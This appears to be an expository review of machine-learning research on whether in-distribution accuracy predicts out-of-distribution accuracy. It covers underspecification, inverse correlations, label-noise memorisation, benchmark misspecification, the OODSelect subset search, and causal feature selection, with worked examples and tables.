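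### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data do not determine which features a model should use, so its out-of-distribution accuracy depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

In an epidemic model, for example, let β be the daily rate at which an infected person passes on a disease, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Growth is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and about 5% in the second. Both models fit the early data equally well, so later data are needed to tell which is right.

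D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate ID model has to use a spurious feature. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Since the marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, any model with the best possible ID accuracy would use them, and all such models would fail in the same way on images without them. The two-cue example has a structural conflict when the object cue is right 80% of the time. When the object cue is right 90% of the time, the example is underspecified, and a model can be robust without losing any ID accuracy.

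To measure the effect on images, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also took a larger BiT network, pretrained on Google's JFT images, and fine-tuned it 30 times. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest severity.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
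| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

For some corruptions, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was more than ten times as large as on ImageNet, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which runs would do best. On ObjectNet, pairs of ResNet-50s with almost the same accuracy gave different answers for 51% of the images on average.

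These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. The standard deviation of 0.2 points on ObjectNet is much smaller than the 26-point difference between the two kinds of network. Variation between seeds can disrupt the linear relation only when it changes OOD accuracy about as much as the choice of model does, as on Camelyon17.

A low correlation among seeds is also weak evidence against the line, because their small differences in ID accuracy may be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The measured error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error rates was only 0.21. If ID accuracy on one sample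 barely predicts ID accuracy on another, we shouldn't expect it to predict OOD accuracy. The true error rates of the larger version of BERT varied more, by about 2.08 points.

The relation can also be weak for linear models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur in clusters whose members almost always appear together, so each model used a different representative from each cluster. The models performed similarly on British test subjects, but the rank correlation between their performance on British and non-British subjects was only 0.135.

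The relation can also be weak among models that differ in more than their seed. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared models that learn from images without labels. Their ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2, but only about 0.6 (an R-squared of 0.36) with accuracy on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A.

### An inverse line on Camelyon17

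None of these cases shows higher ID accuracy going with lower OOD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such reversals in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, starting with Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNet networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds and retrained only the final layer, starting from random weights. They did this with ten new seeds per network and saved the classifier after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary ERM classifiers.

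They also trained classifiers in groups of 24 with a penalty for similarity. The training loss was

classification loss + λ × diversity loss.

The diversity loss compares the gradients of each pair of classifiers. A classifier's gradient measures how strongly its answer responds to small changes in each feature. The loss is high when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, so minimising it pushes them to use different features. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because this gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

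They plotted the classifiers from each pretrained network separately. As ERM training continued, ID accuracy tended to rise slightly while OOD accuracy fell. The range of ID accuracies was so narrow that this was sometimes visible only in enlarged plots. The diverse classifiers spanned a much wider range, with plots running from 70% to 100% ID accuracy, which made the downward trend obvious. In many plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy but peaked before ID accuracy did, after which further gains on the training hospitals came with lower accuracy on the new hospital.

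This shows that a reversal can occur on real medical images, but the set-up limits what we can conclude from it. Classifiers that share a DenseNet use the same features and differ only in how they weight them. The experiment therefore leaves out improvements to the features themselves, which produce the rising line in the two-cue example. Teney and colleagues had not tried the diversity method on whole networks because of the compute required. The clearest part of the pattern also comes from classifiers that a special penalty pushed away from the ERM solution, so it is weak evidence about the models that developers would normally compare.

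The trade-off depends on the method as well as the task. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods for Camelyon17 exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments. These methods use task knowledge that ERM doesn't use.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues then tested five other datasets without the diversity method. They compared ERM with standard adjustments, such as balancing the classes or training on blends of two examples, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. They report inverse patterns of varying strength on four of the five datasets.

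| Dataset | Task | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort research papers from later years into 172 fields | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two classes of bird apart when the usual backgrounds are swapped | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments, scored on the worst group | Trade-off with full fine-tuning, minimal with frozen features |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Identify gender in later portraits | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
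| WildTime-MIMIC | Predict readmission to hospital in later years | Mostly rising |

WildTime-arXiv is the strongest of these examples, because time alone produced the shift and the models were whole networks. The range is again small, with ID accuracies from about 44% to 54% and OOD accuracies from about 39% to 49% in Teney and colleagues' plot. Some of the variation also comes from methods that deliberately change how often a model predicts each class, which can raise accuracy when label frequencies change and lower it when they don't.

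The result on Waterbirds is less surprising. This synthetic dataset links each class of bird to a type of background in the training data and reverses the link in the test data. Its OOD score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background, so the plots partly show a conflict between average and worst-group accuracy. In one plot, ID accuracy ranges from about 87% to 97% and worst-group accuracy from about 52% to 88%.

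In their plots, Teney and colleagues highlight two checkpoints from each training run, the one with the best ID accuracy and the one with the best OOD accuracy. By definition, each is at least as good as the other on the accuracy it was selected for, so a line between them can't slope upward, even if both accuracies fluctuate at random. The evidence for a trade-off has to come from the full cloud of points and from the size of the gap between the two checkpoints.

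### Why a useful feature can do harm

Teney and colleagues also prove that a reversal can occur in linear regression. In their setting, some features have the same relationship to the target on both distributions, while each spurious feature equals the target plus an amount of noise that depends on the distribution. When a model fitted to ID data gains one more spurious feature, its ID error falls because the feature carries some new information, but its OOD error rises if the feature's noise changes enough between the two distributions.

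Consider the simplest case, with a target of variance 1 and a single spurious feature. Without the feature, the best prediction is always the average, and the squared error is 1 on both distributions. If the feature's noise has variance 0.25 on the ID data, regression gives it a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and ID error falls to 0.2. If the noise has variance v on the OOD data, the error there is

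(1 − 0.8)² + 0.8² × v = 0.04 + 0.64v.

The feature still helps when v is below 1.5, though less than on the ID data. Above 1.5, using it makes predictions worse, and at v = 4 the error is 2.6. A feature can therefore become much less reliable before it harms OOD predictions, which may be one reason inverse lines are rarer than spurious features. The theorem shows that reversals are possible but not how often real shifts meet its condition.

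### Did earlier studies compare the wrong models?

Wenzel and colleagues found no pair of datasets in their survey where OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues argue that such studies missed reversals because they sampled too narrow a range of models. Different architectures often learn similar features, and researchers tend to keep the models with the highest ID accuracy. If robust models have slightly lower ID accuracy, this selection excludes them from the results.

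They support the argument by replotting their own Camelyon17 data. When they kept only the ERM classifiers trained for ten passes and combined all the pretrained networks in one plot, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, much like one of the patterns in Wenzel and colleagues' survey.

This convincingly explains how a vertical line can hide a reversal, but it doesn't undermine the tight rising lines. On CIFAR-10, even weak classical models and partly trained networks stayed close to the line that Miller and colleagues found. Teney and colleagues expect rising lines when the shift is small, as with ImageNetV2, and inverse lines only when it is larger. They call this ordering informal, and shift size can't fully explain the difference, since their Camelyon17 classifiers show both rising and falling trends under a single shift.

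The disagreement matters most for choosing models. Wenzel and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on ID accuracy, while Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions. They also warn that choosing models by ID accuracy, as is common on DomainBed, makes it impossible to discover methods that give up some ID accuracy for robustness. Developers without OOD data can do little with this warning, because lower ID accuracy does not by itself indicate robustness. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that no reliable method exists for identifying the models with high OOD accuracy.

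*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether language models that do better on one OOD dataset than their ID performance predicts also tend to do better than predicted on others. Models with better ID performance are likely to do better on all the OOD datasets, which makes the OOD scores correlate with one another. The paper therefore uses partial correlation, which subtracts the part of each OOD score that ID performance predicts and correlates what is left.

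### Memorised label noise

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. To learn a wrong label, a network has to use details unrelated to the true class, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Relying on these features may lower accuracy only slightly on ID data, but can lower it much more when a shift changes them.

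In their first experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a version of Colored MNIST, a digit task in which colour is a misleading clue. They flipped some of the training labels at random. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but the correlation became negative when many were. The OOD test labels were correct, so errors in them don't explain the fall in OOD accuracy.

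In the second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues used satellite images with five kinds of building or land use. They selected the training images so that region and label were linked in 90% of them, then added label noise with 50% probability. Because there were five classes, the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of image. They trained about 400 networks with various architectures, widths and training settings, and used later images from the original WILDS dataset as the OOD test set.

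| Training data and method | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, all fitted | Rising |
| Noisy labels, all fitted | Falling |
| Noisy labels, not all fitted | Rising, but weaker than with correct labels |
| Noisy labels, no link between region and label | Almost none |

The networks in the third row were narrower, had a stronger penalty on their weights or stopped training early, so they did not memorise all the noise. An inverse line required the link between region and label, the noise, and memorisation of that noise. The first and last rows show that neither the link nor the noise was enough by itself.

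More data of the same kind may not improve OOD accuracy. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, Sanyal and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and enlarged the training set. ID accuracy rose because the classifier learned the useful feature better, but OOD accuracy fell because the classifier also used more nuisance features to fit the additional wrong labels. When all the labels were correct, both accuracies rose with more data.

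### When does the noise theorem apply?

Sanyal and colleagues prove that a linear classifier must have a high OOD error under certain conditions. They assume that a few signal features determine the true label and that the shift changes only the nuisance features. The classifier must then meet three conditions:

- It gives weight to many nuisance features, and none of these weights is negligible or extremely large.
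- On average, the shift moves the nuisance features against the classifier's weights, which pushes its score towards the wrong answer.
- The classifier's scores on ID examples are close enough to the decision boundary for the combined push to carry them across.

Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 nuisance features, and the shift moves every one by 0.25 in the harmful direction. The score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5, enough to reverse a correct decision with a score of 1. With only 20 such features, the score falls by 0.5 and the decision stays correct. This is why memorising more noise does more damage under the shift, even though each weight is small.

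The second condition is the hardest to meet. In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, the shift is almost perpendicular to any classifier's weights, so its many small effects on the classifier's output nearly cancel. Sanyal and colleagues instead simulate a shift that points against the weights of each trained classifier, as an adversary would. When they varied the angle, the relation was inverse if the shift was within 45 degrees of the most harmful direction, and it became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees.

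They argue that real shifts are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights and that a slight misalignment is enough for the theorem. The theorem does hold under slight misalignment if the classifier uses enough nuisance features, but the simulation suggests that a clear inverse line needs a strong misalignment. A spurious feature can cause strong misalignment because every model learns to rely on it during training, and the shift then makes it misleading. This may be why the satellite networks needed the link between region and label.

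The 50% noise rate also limits how widely the result applies, because it is far above the roughly 12% of wrong labels that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet's test set. Classifiers' accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 fall very close to a line, so ordinary labelling errors evidently don't reverse the relation there.

### Curves instead of lines

A relation can also be precise without being straight. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied subpopulation shifts, which change only the proportions of the groups. In one dataset, most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors. The majority group consists of images that fit this pattern, and the minority group of those that don't. The majority made up about 90% of the training data but only half of the OOD test data, so

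ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy.

Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the minority against its accuracy on the majority, the points formed a crescent, which they call a moon shape. Along part of the crescent, models that were more accurate on the majority were consistently less accurate on the minority.

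Three invented models show how this bends the relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

| Model | Majority | Minority | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Relies on the setting | 80% | 40% | 76% | 60% |
| Recognises the animal | 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

A straight line through the first and last models predicts an OOD accuracy of 72% for the middle one, which is 12 points too high. The relation is still curved on the probit scale, where the prediction is about 10 points too high. OOD accuracy rises from the first model to the middle one even though minority accuracy falls, so the harm to the smaller group doesn't show in the average. For OOD accuracy to fall while ID accuracy rises, the minority would have to lose between one and nine points for each point the majority gains.

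The curve was more pronounced on the three datasets with a spurious feature than on the three, including PACS and Office-Home, where the minority was merely rare. In controlled experiments, strengthening the spurious correlation bent the curve more. The shape also persisted across architectures and training times, with or without pretraining.

The models lie on a curve because of what they learn from the data, not because the arithmetic requires it. A developer could reach any point on the straight line between two models by choosing between them at random for each image. Because the points lie close to one curve, ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy well for anyone who knows the curve's shape.

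### Images on which better models do worse

The most complete reversal comes from a test set designed to produce one. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models classify each image correctly as their overall accuracy improves. For most images, the success rate rises or stays about the same, but for some it falls over part of the range. One photograph shows corn cobs that look like honeycomb at low resolution. Weak models classify it as honeycomb, while somewhat better ones reject that label but don't yet confidently classify it as corn.

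Kaplun and colleagues collected such images from CINIC-10. To avoid wrong or ambiguous labels, they kept only images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, measured how much the success rate on each image fell as the networks improved, and chose the 100 images in each class with the largest drops. The resulting 1,000 images form CIFAR-10-Neg.

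As standard networks improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points. The way its images were selected guarantees some drop for ResNet-18, but DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, showed the same pattern, so different architectures go wrong on the same images. On the full CINIC-10 dataset, from which the subset was drawn, accuracy rises with CIFAR-10 accuracy, and the linear fit is one of the tightest. Because CIFAR-10-Neg was found by search, it does not show how often a natural shift would reverse the relation.

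CIFAR-10-Neg counts against the simplest explanation of the line. In Recht and colleagues' account, a more skilled model is more likely to classify any given image correctly. Kaplun and colleagues prove that images like those in CIFAR-10-Neg cannot exist under that account. The account can still be a good approximation for a whole test set, where such images are a minority.

Pretraining restored a positive relation on CIFAR-10-Neg, both for CLIP and for networks pretrained on ImageNet. It also eliminated most of the declines in success rates on CIFAR-10's own test images. The CLIP result on CIFAR-10-Neg is partly due to how the set was built, because a fine-tuned CLIP model was used to select which images could enter it. The ImageNet result also needs some caution, since CINIC-10 includes images from ImageNet and the pretrained networks may already have been trained on some of them at higher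 resolution. The improvement on CIFAR-10's own images is better evidence that pretraining changes which features a network learns.

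## Are benchmarks that show a line the right tests of robustness?

Inverse lines are rare on whole benchmarks. This may be because spurious features seldom do much harm outside the training data, or because the benchmarks leave those features almost as useful as they were in training. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* A test that penalises spurious features should lower the accuracy of models that use them. Yet ERM, which does nothing to avoid such features, often has the highest OOD accuracy, and models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that most of these benchmarks lack the harmful shifts that researchers use them to study.

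Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays that used chest tubes as a cue. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosing the condition. Such a model would look robust at a second hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs had also been treated, but it could still miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

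### When does a shift expose a spurious feature?

Let f_all be the most accurate classifier on the training distribution, and f_stable the most accurate one that uses only features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. A pair of ID and OOD datasets is well specified if

OOD accuracy of f_stable > OOD accuracy of f_all.

If the inequality fails, the benchmark is misspecified, because a model gains nothing by ignoring the spurious features. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) identify two kinds of shift that can satisfy such a condition. The spurious feature's correlation with the label can reverse, or its signal can become weak enough relative to its noise.

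A simple Gaussian example shows how much change is enough. Suppose each X-ray gets two scores, one for signs of disease in the lung and one for a chest tube. In training, half of the patients have a collapsed lung. Both scores have mean +1 for these patients and −1 for the others, and within each group the scores are independent with variance 1. The classifier f_stable uses only the lung score and is right for Φ(1) = 84.1% of patients. The classifier f_all adds the two scores and is right for Φ(2/√2) = 92.1%.

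At a new hospital, the lung score has the same distribution as before, but the tube score is centred on +m and −m and has variance v. f_stable still has an accuracy of 84.1%, while f_all now has an accuracy of Φ((1 + m)/√(1 + v)). The benchmark is therefore well specified when (1 + m)/√(1 + v) is below 1.

| Tube score at the new hospital | m | v | Accuracy of f_all | Well specified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
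| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 92.1% | No |
| Somewhat weaker | 0.6 | 1 | 87.1% | No |
| Uninformative | 0 | 1 | 76.0% | Yes |
| Much noisier | 1 | 4 | 81.4% | Yes |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 50.0% | Yes |

The tube score doesn't have to become misleading. If its noise stays the same, the benchmark is well specified once m falls below about 0.41.

On a well-specified benchmark, f_all has higher ID accuracy than f_stable but lower OOD accuracy, so a line through these two points slopes downward. This could not happen if every possible model fell close to a single rising line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore say that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold.

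The inference is weaker for real plots because they contain only the models that researchers have trained. Suppose every model in a plot relies on the tube as f_all does, and the models differ only in how clearly they detect disease in the lung. If the tube score is uninformative at the new hospital, every model loses 0.71 on the probit scale. The points then form a perfect rising line even though the benchmark is well specified, and f_stable would lie well above that line. A tight line among ERM models is therefore a reason to suspect that a benchmark is misspecified, but not proof.

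The absence of a line doesn't prove the opposite either, because the points can scatter when the test set has few independent examples, as may happen on Camelyon17, or when many of its labels are wrong. Comparing models that do and don't use a suspected feature is a more direct test, but it requires knowing which feature to suspect.

### Which benchmarks pass?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, among others. Most of the leading datasets showed accuracy on the line, so the researchers class them as misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They list only a few as well specified.

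The design of these datasets helps explain the result. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which the test data contain new kinds of examples, from correlation shift, in which a spurious feature's relation to the label changes. It classifies PACS and VLCS as diversity shift. A network trained on photographs and tested on sketches must handle unfamiliar images, but the design doesn't ensure that shortcuts learned from the photographs will give wrong answers on the sketches.

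Colored MNIST includes a domain that reverses the link between colour and label, but the result still depends on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to the dataset. Accuracy on the reversed domain was still far below that on a typical domain when colour mostly agreed with the label in the new domain, but the gap was much smaller when colour mostly disagreed. Whether a benchmark is well specified therefore depends on the particular choice of training and test data, not on the dataset as a whole.

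The amount of training data can also affect how clearly a benchmark separates two approaches. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used a version of Colored MNIST to compare ERM with a model that was given greyscale images and so could not rely on colour. With 500 training examples, OOD accuracy was 69.0% for ERM and 82.0% for the greyscale model. With 2,000, it was 90.0% and 93.0%, so the gap shrank from 13 percentage points to 3.

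The conclusion also depends on which score is used. Stanford HAI reports that the team found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, the collection of online comments. But a later study, described below, found a correlation of 0.98 between ID accuracy and average OOD accuracy on these comments. The two findings are compatible if average accuracy stays high while models fail on smaller groups, as happened in the original WILDS experiments.

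### What an average can hide

Suppose 70% of the OOD images are ordinary and 30% are hard. Model K has higher ID accuracy than model J, and they score as follows.

| Model | Ordinary images | Hard images | All OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 80% | 60% | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74% |
| K | 90% | 40% | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75% |

Overall accuracy rises by one point while accuracy on the hard images falls by 20. With this mix, a gain of 10 points on the ordinary images can offset a loss of up to 23 points on the hard ones. If more models followed the same pattern, ID and OOD accuracy would rise together, and the plot would not show that the models with higher overall accuracy did worse on the hard images, which make up nearly a third of the data.

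The curves that Liang and colleagues found have the same cause, but those researchers knew which images belonged to the minority group. Most datasets don't label such groups. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore introduce OODSelect, which searches for hidden groups using only the models' right and wrong answers.

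### How OODSelect works

The method starts with hundreds or thousands of models, trained on the same ID data but with different architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters. It records which OOD examples each model gets right in a table with one row per model and one column per example. An entry is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here is an invented table with three models and five images.

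| Model | ID accuracy | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | All five images | Images 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Q | 80% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| R | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |

Models with higher ID accuracy tend to do better over all five images but do worse on images 4 and 5. OODSelect searches for the set of S examples with the most negative correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on that set, both on the probit scale.

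Trying every possible set would take far too long. The method instead gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ × (S − Σ s_j)².

The second term penalises sets of the wrong size, and λ controls how strongly. The search is then repeated for different values of S.

A search over so many sets could find a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore split the models at random, using 60% to choose the examples, 20% to choose the search settings, and 20% to calculate the reported correlation. They also compare the chosen examples with two control sets of the same size, one drawn at random and one made up of the examples that the most models got wrong. They use the second control to check whether the search has merely found difficult or mislabelled examples.

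### Large subsets with a falling trend

The most striking result comes from chest X-rays. The models were trained on four collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The OOD data were 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. The table gives the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy for sets of different sizes.

| X-rays in the set | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
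|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A plot in the same paper gives somewhat different values, 0.86 for the whole set and −0.60 for 55,000 X-rays. The −0.60 differs from the table's value by about one standard error. With either source's values, the relation is negative on 77% of the X-rays and strongly positive on the whole set.

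The control using the X-rays that models misclassify most often is less reassuring than the paper suggests. Its correlation is zero for the smallest sets, probably because almost no model gets any of those X-rays right, so accuracy barely varies between models. For sets of 2,500 to 15,000, the correlation ranges from −0.22 to −0.44. Difficulty therefore seems to account for some of the inverse relation, though these correlations are much weaker than those for the sets OODSelect picks.

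In Terra Incognita, the models were trained on images from three camera locations and tested on a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 on all the new images but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000. Bobcats in the subset tended to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out tended to be centred and in daylight. The strong overall correlation contrasts with the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who trained networks on a single location from this dataset and found scatter plots with no clear trend.

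Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse relation. The next table shows the largest set that met this threshold in each dataset.

| OOD data | Examples | Largest inverse set | Share | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
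| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

PACS has by far the smallest share. Even its set of 250 sketches had a correlation of only −0.33, and the correlation was close to zero once the set included 60% of the sketches. The results for the other datasets are more informative because the method does not find a large inverse set everywhere.

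### How much do the subsets prove?

The pattern holds in the held-out models, so it isn't an accident of the models used in the search. It also held in a stricter check on the X-rays, where the search and the final result used models from different architecture families. Only the strength of the correlations changed.

The size of a subset is harder to interpret. When accuracy is plotted in plain percentages, the trend on a set of images is the average of the trends on the individual images, so a few steeply falling trends can outweigh many slightly rising ones. In the invented table, adding image 1 to images 4 and 5 gives the three models accuracies of 67%, 67% and 33%. The trend still falls, so three of the five images form an inverse set, although better models do worse on only two of them. Likewise, the 55,000 X-rays may include many on which better models do better.

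Correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. If accuracy fell by one point on 70% of the images and rose by 10 on the rest, overall accuracy would rise by 2.3 points, but the correlation on that 70% could still be close to −1. Developers need to know the loss in percentage points to judge how serious it is.

The search chose X-rays because they showed a falling trend, then measured the trend on the same X-rays with held-out models, so it does not give a rule for recognising such X-rays among new ones. Kaplun and colleagues found images with falling success rates even in CIFAR-10's own test set, where there is no shift. Running the same search on held-out ID examples would show how much of the effect comes from the shift.

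It would help to know what the chosen examples have in common, but the evidence is limited. Among the chosen X-rays, 68% had a label for a less common condition of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of the full set. The proportions of patients by sex and race also differed significantly, as did the proportion with support devices, a category that can include chest tubes. These differences could point to shortcuts, but a seven-point gap cannot explain why the trend reverses. For datasets without medical records, the researchers asked AI models to describe how the chosen examples differed. The answers included frost and glare for Terra Incognita and, implausibly, X-rays for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs. The researchers report that this approach gave inconsistent results.

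They also tested vision-language models such as CLIP zero-shot on the chosen examples. The relation was positive again, with correlations of at least 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita and 0.94 on the X-rays. The inverse relation therefore varies with the model, even on the same examples. It may depend on training on the ID data, which would make sense if that training teaches the shortcut. The researchers warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because neither set is in-distribution for a zero-shot model, or both are if its training data included these public datasets.

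### Is a feature that helps on average spurious?

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a correlation can help on natural data as a whole and still be spurious, because natural datasets can carry the same bias in both training and test data. If a system associates certain occupations with men, and most examples in both sets fit the stereotype, its average accuracy may be high while it fails the people who don't fit. By this argument, the lack of inverse lines in Wenzel and colleagues' survey does not rule out spurious correlations.

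A large study of tabular data supports the opposing view. Many researchers expect causal features to generalise best because they think the mechanism linking a cause to its effect should be the same everywhere. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this expectation on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, benefits and politics, most of them from TableShift.

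They sorted the features of each task using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal, because these affect the risk of the disease and it is hard to argue the reverse. They classed obesity and diet as arguably causal, because these can both affect diabetes and be affected by it. They classed high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes it. They then trained about 42,000 models on different sets of features.

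Models that used all the features had the best ID and OOD accuracy on every task, within the margin of error. On seven tasks, they lost significantly less accuracy under the shift than causal models. The causal models' accuracy fell clearly less on only one task, hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved OOD accuracy on all five tasks that had anti-causal features. IRM and other algorithms inspired by causal theory did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

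Some of the full models' advantage comes from having more information. In the two tasks based on intensive-care records, the causal models had five features and the full models had 7,491. Nastl and Hardt excluded doubtful features from the causal models, so they may have missed real causes. However, they tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and none significantly beat the full set except in predicting pupils' answers at new schools. There, the better subsets all left out the skill being tested, which almost certainly affects whether a pupil answers correctly.

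Nastl and Hardt make clear that the results do not contradict causal theory. In theory, a model that uses only causal features has the lowest worst-case error when the data include all the direct causes and the shift can change the other features by any amount. Under a mild shift, non-causal features may still be informative, so that model may not have the lowest error.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the theory's assumptions failed in these tasks. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, the relation to the target changed most for many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured factors affected the relationship. In a simulation, the full model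 did better when the non-causal features kept their relation to the target, and the causal model did better when that relation reversed.

The two sides therefore agree on much of the evidence. Non-causal features stayed useful under the shifts that Nastl and Hardt tested, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified when this happens. The two sides still disagree about how often harmful shifts occur in practice. Nastl and Hardt place the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods, who would have to provide real datasets on which those methods succeed.

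### Choosing a better test

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line. They advise against averaging results across datasets, which can hide important differences, and against selecting models with tests that don't reflect the intended use. They suggest finding suitable data by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between a shortcut and the label.

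The first recommendation carries some risk, because noise can also keep a benchmark from showing a line. It also suits only one purpose. A hospital that wants to know how well a model will work on its typical patients needs a representative sample of them, whether or not the results form a line. A test of whether a model relies on chest tubes needs patients without tubes, even if such patients are rare.

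Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues propose running OODSelect on every new benchmark and reporting accuracy on any large inverse subset alongside average accuracy. They published their subsets, so other researchers can test a model on them without training thousands of other models. But a method that does well only on these subsets could be less accurate elsewhere. They therefore ask for methods that improve both subset accuracy and average accuracy.

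Another approach is to create a shift of known strength. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* does this for text from two sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals. In its training data, the outcome is about four times as common in one source as in the other, so a model can use signs of the source to predict the outcome. The test sets range from a stronger version of this imbalance to its reverse, while the overall shares of each outcome and source stay fixed. The main experiments covered drug abuse, hospital deaths and hate speech.

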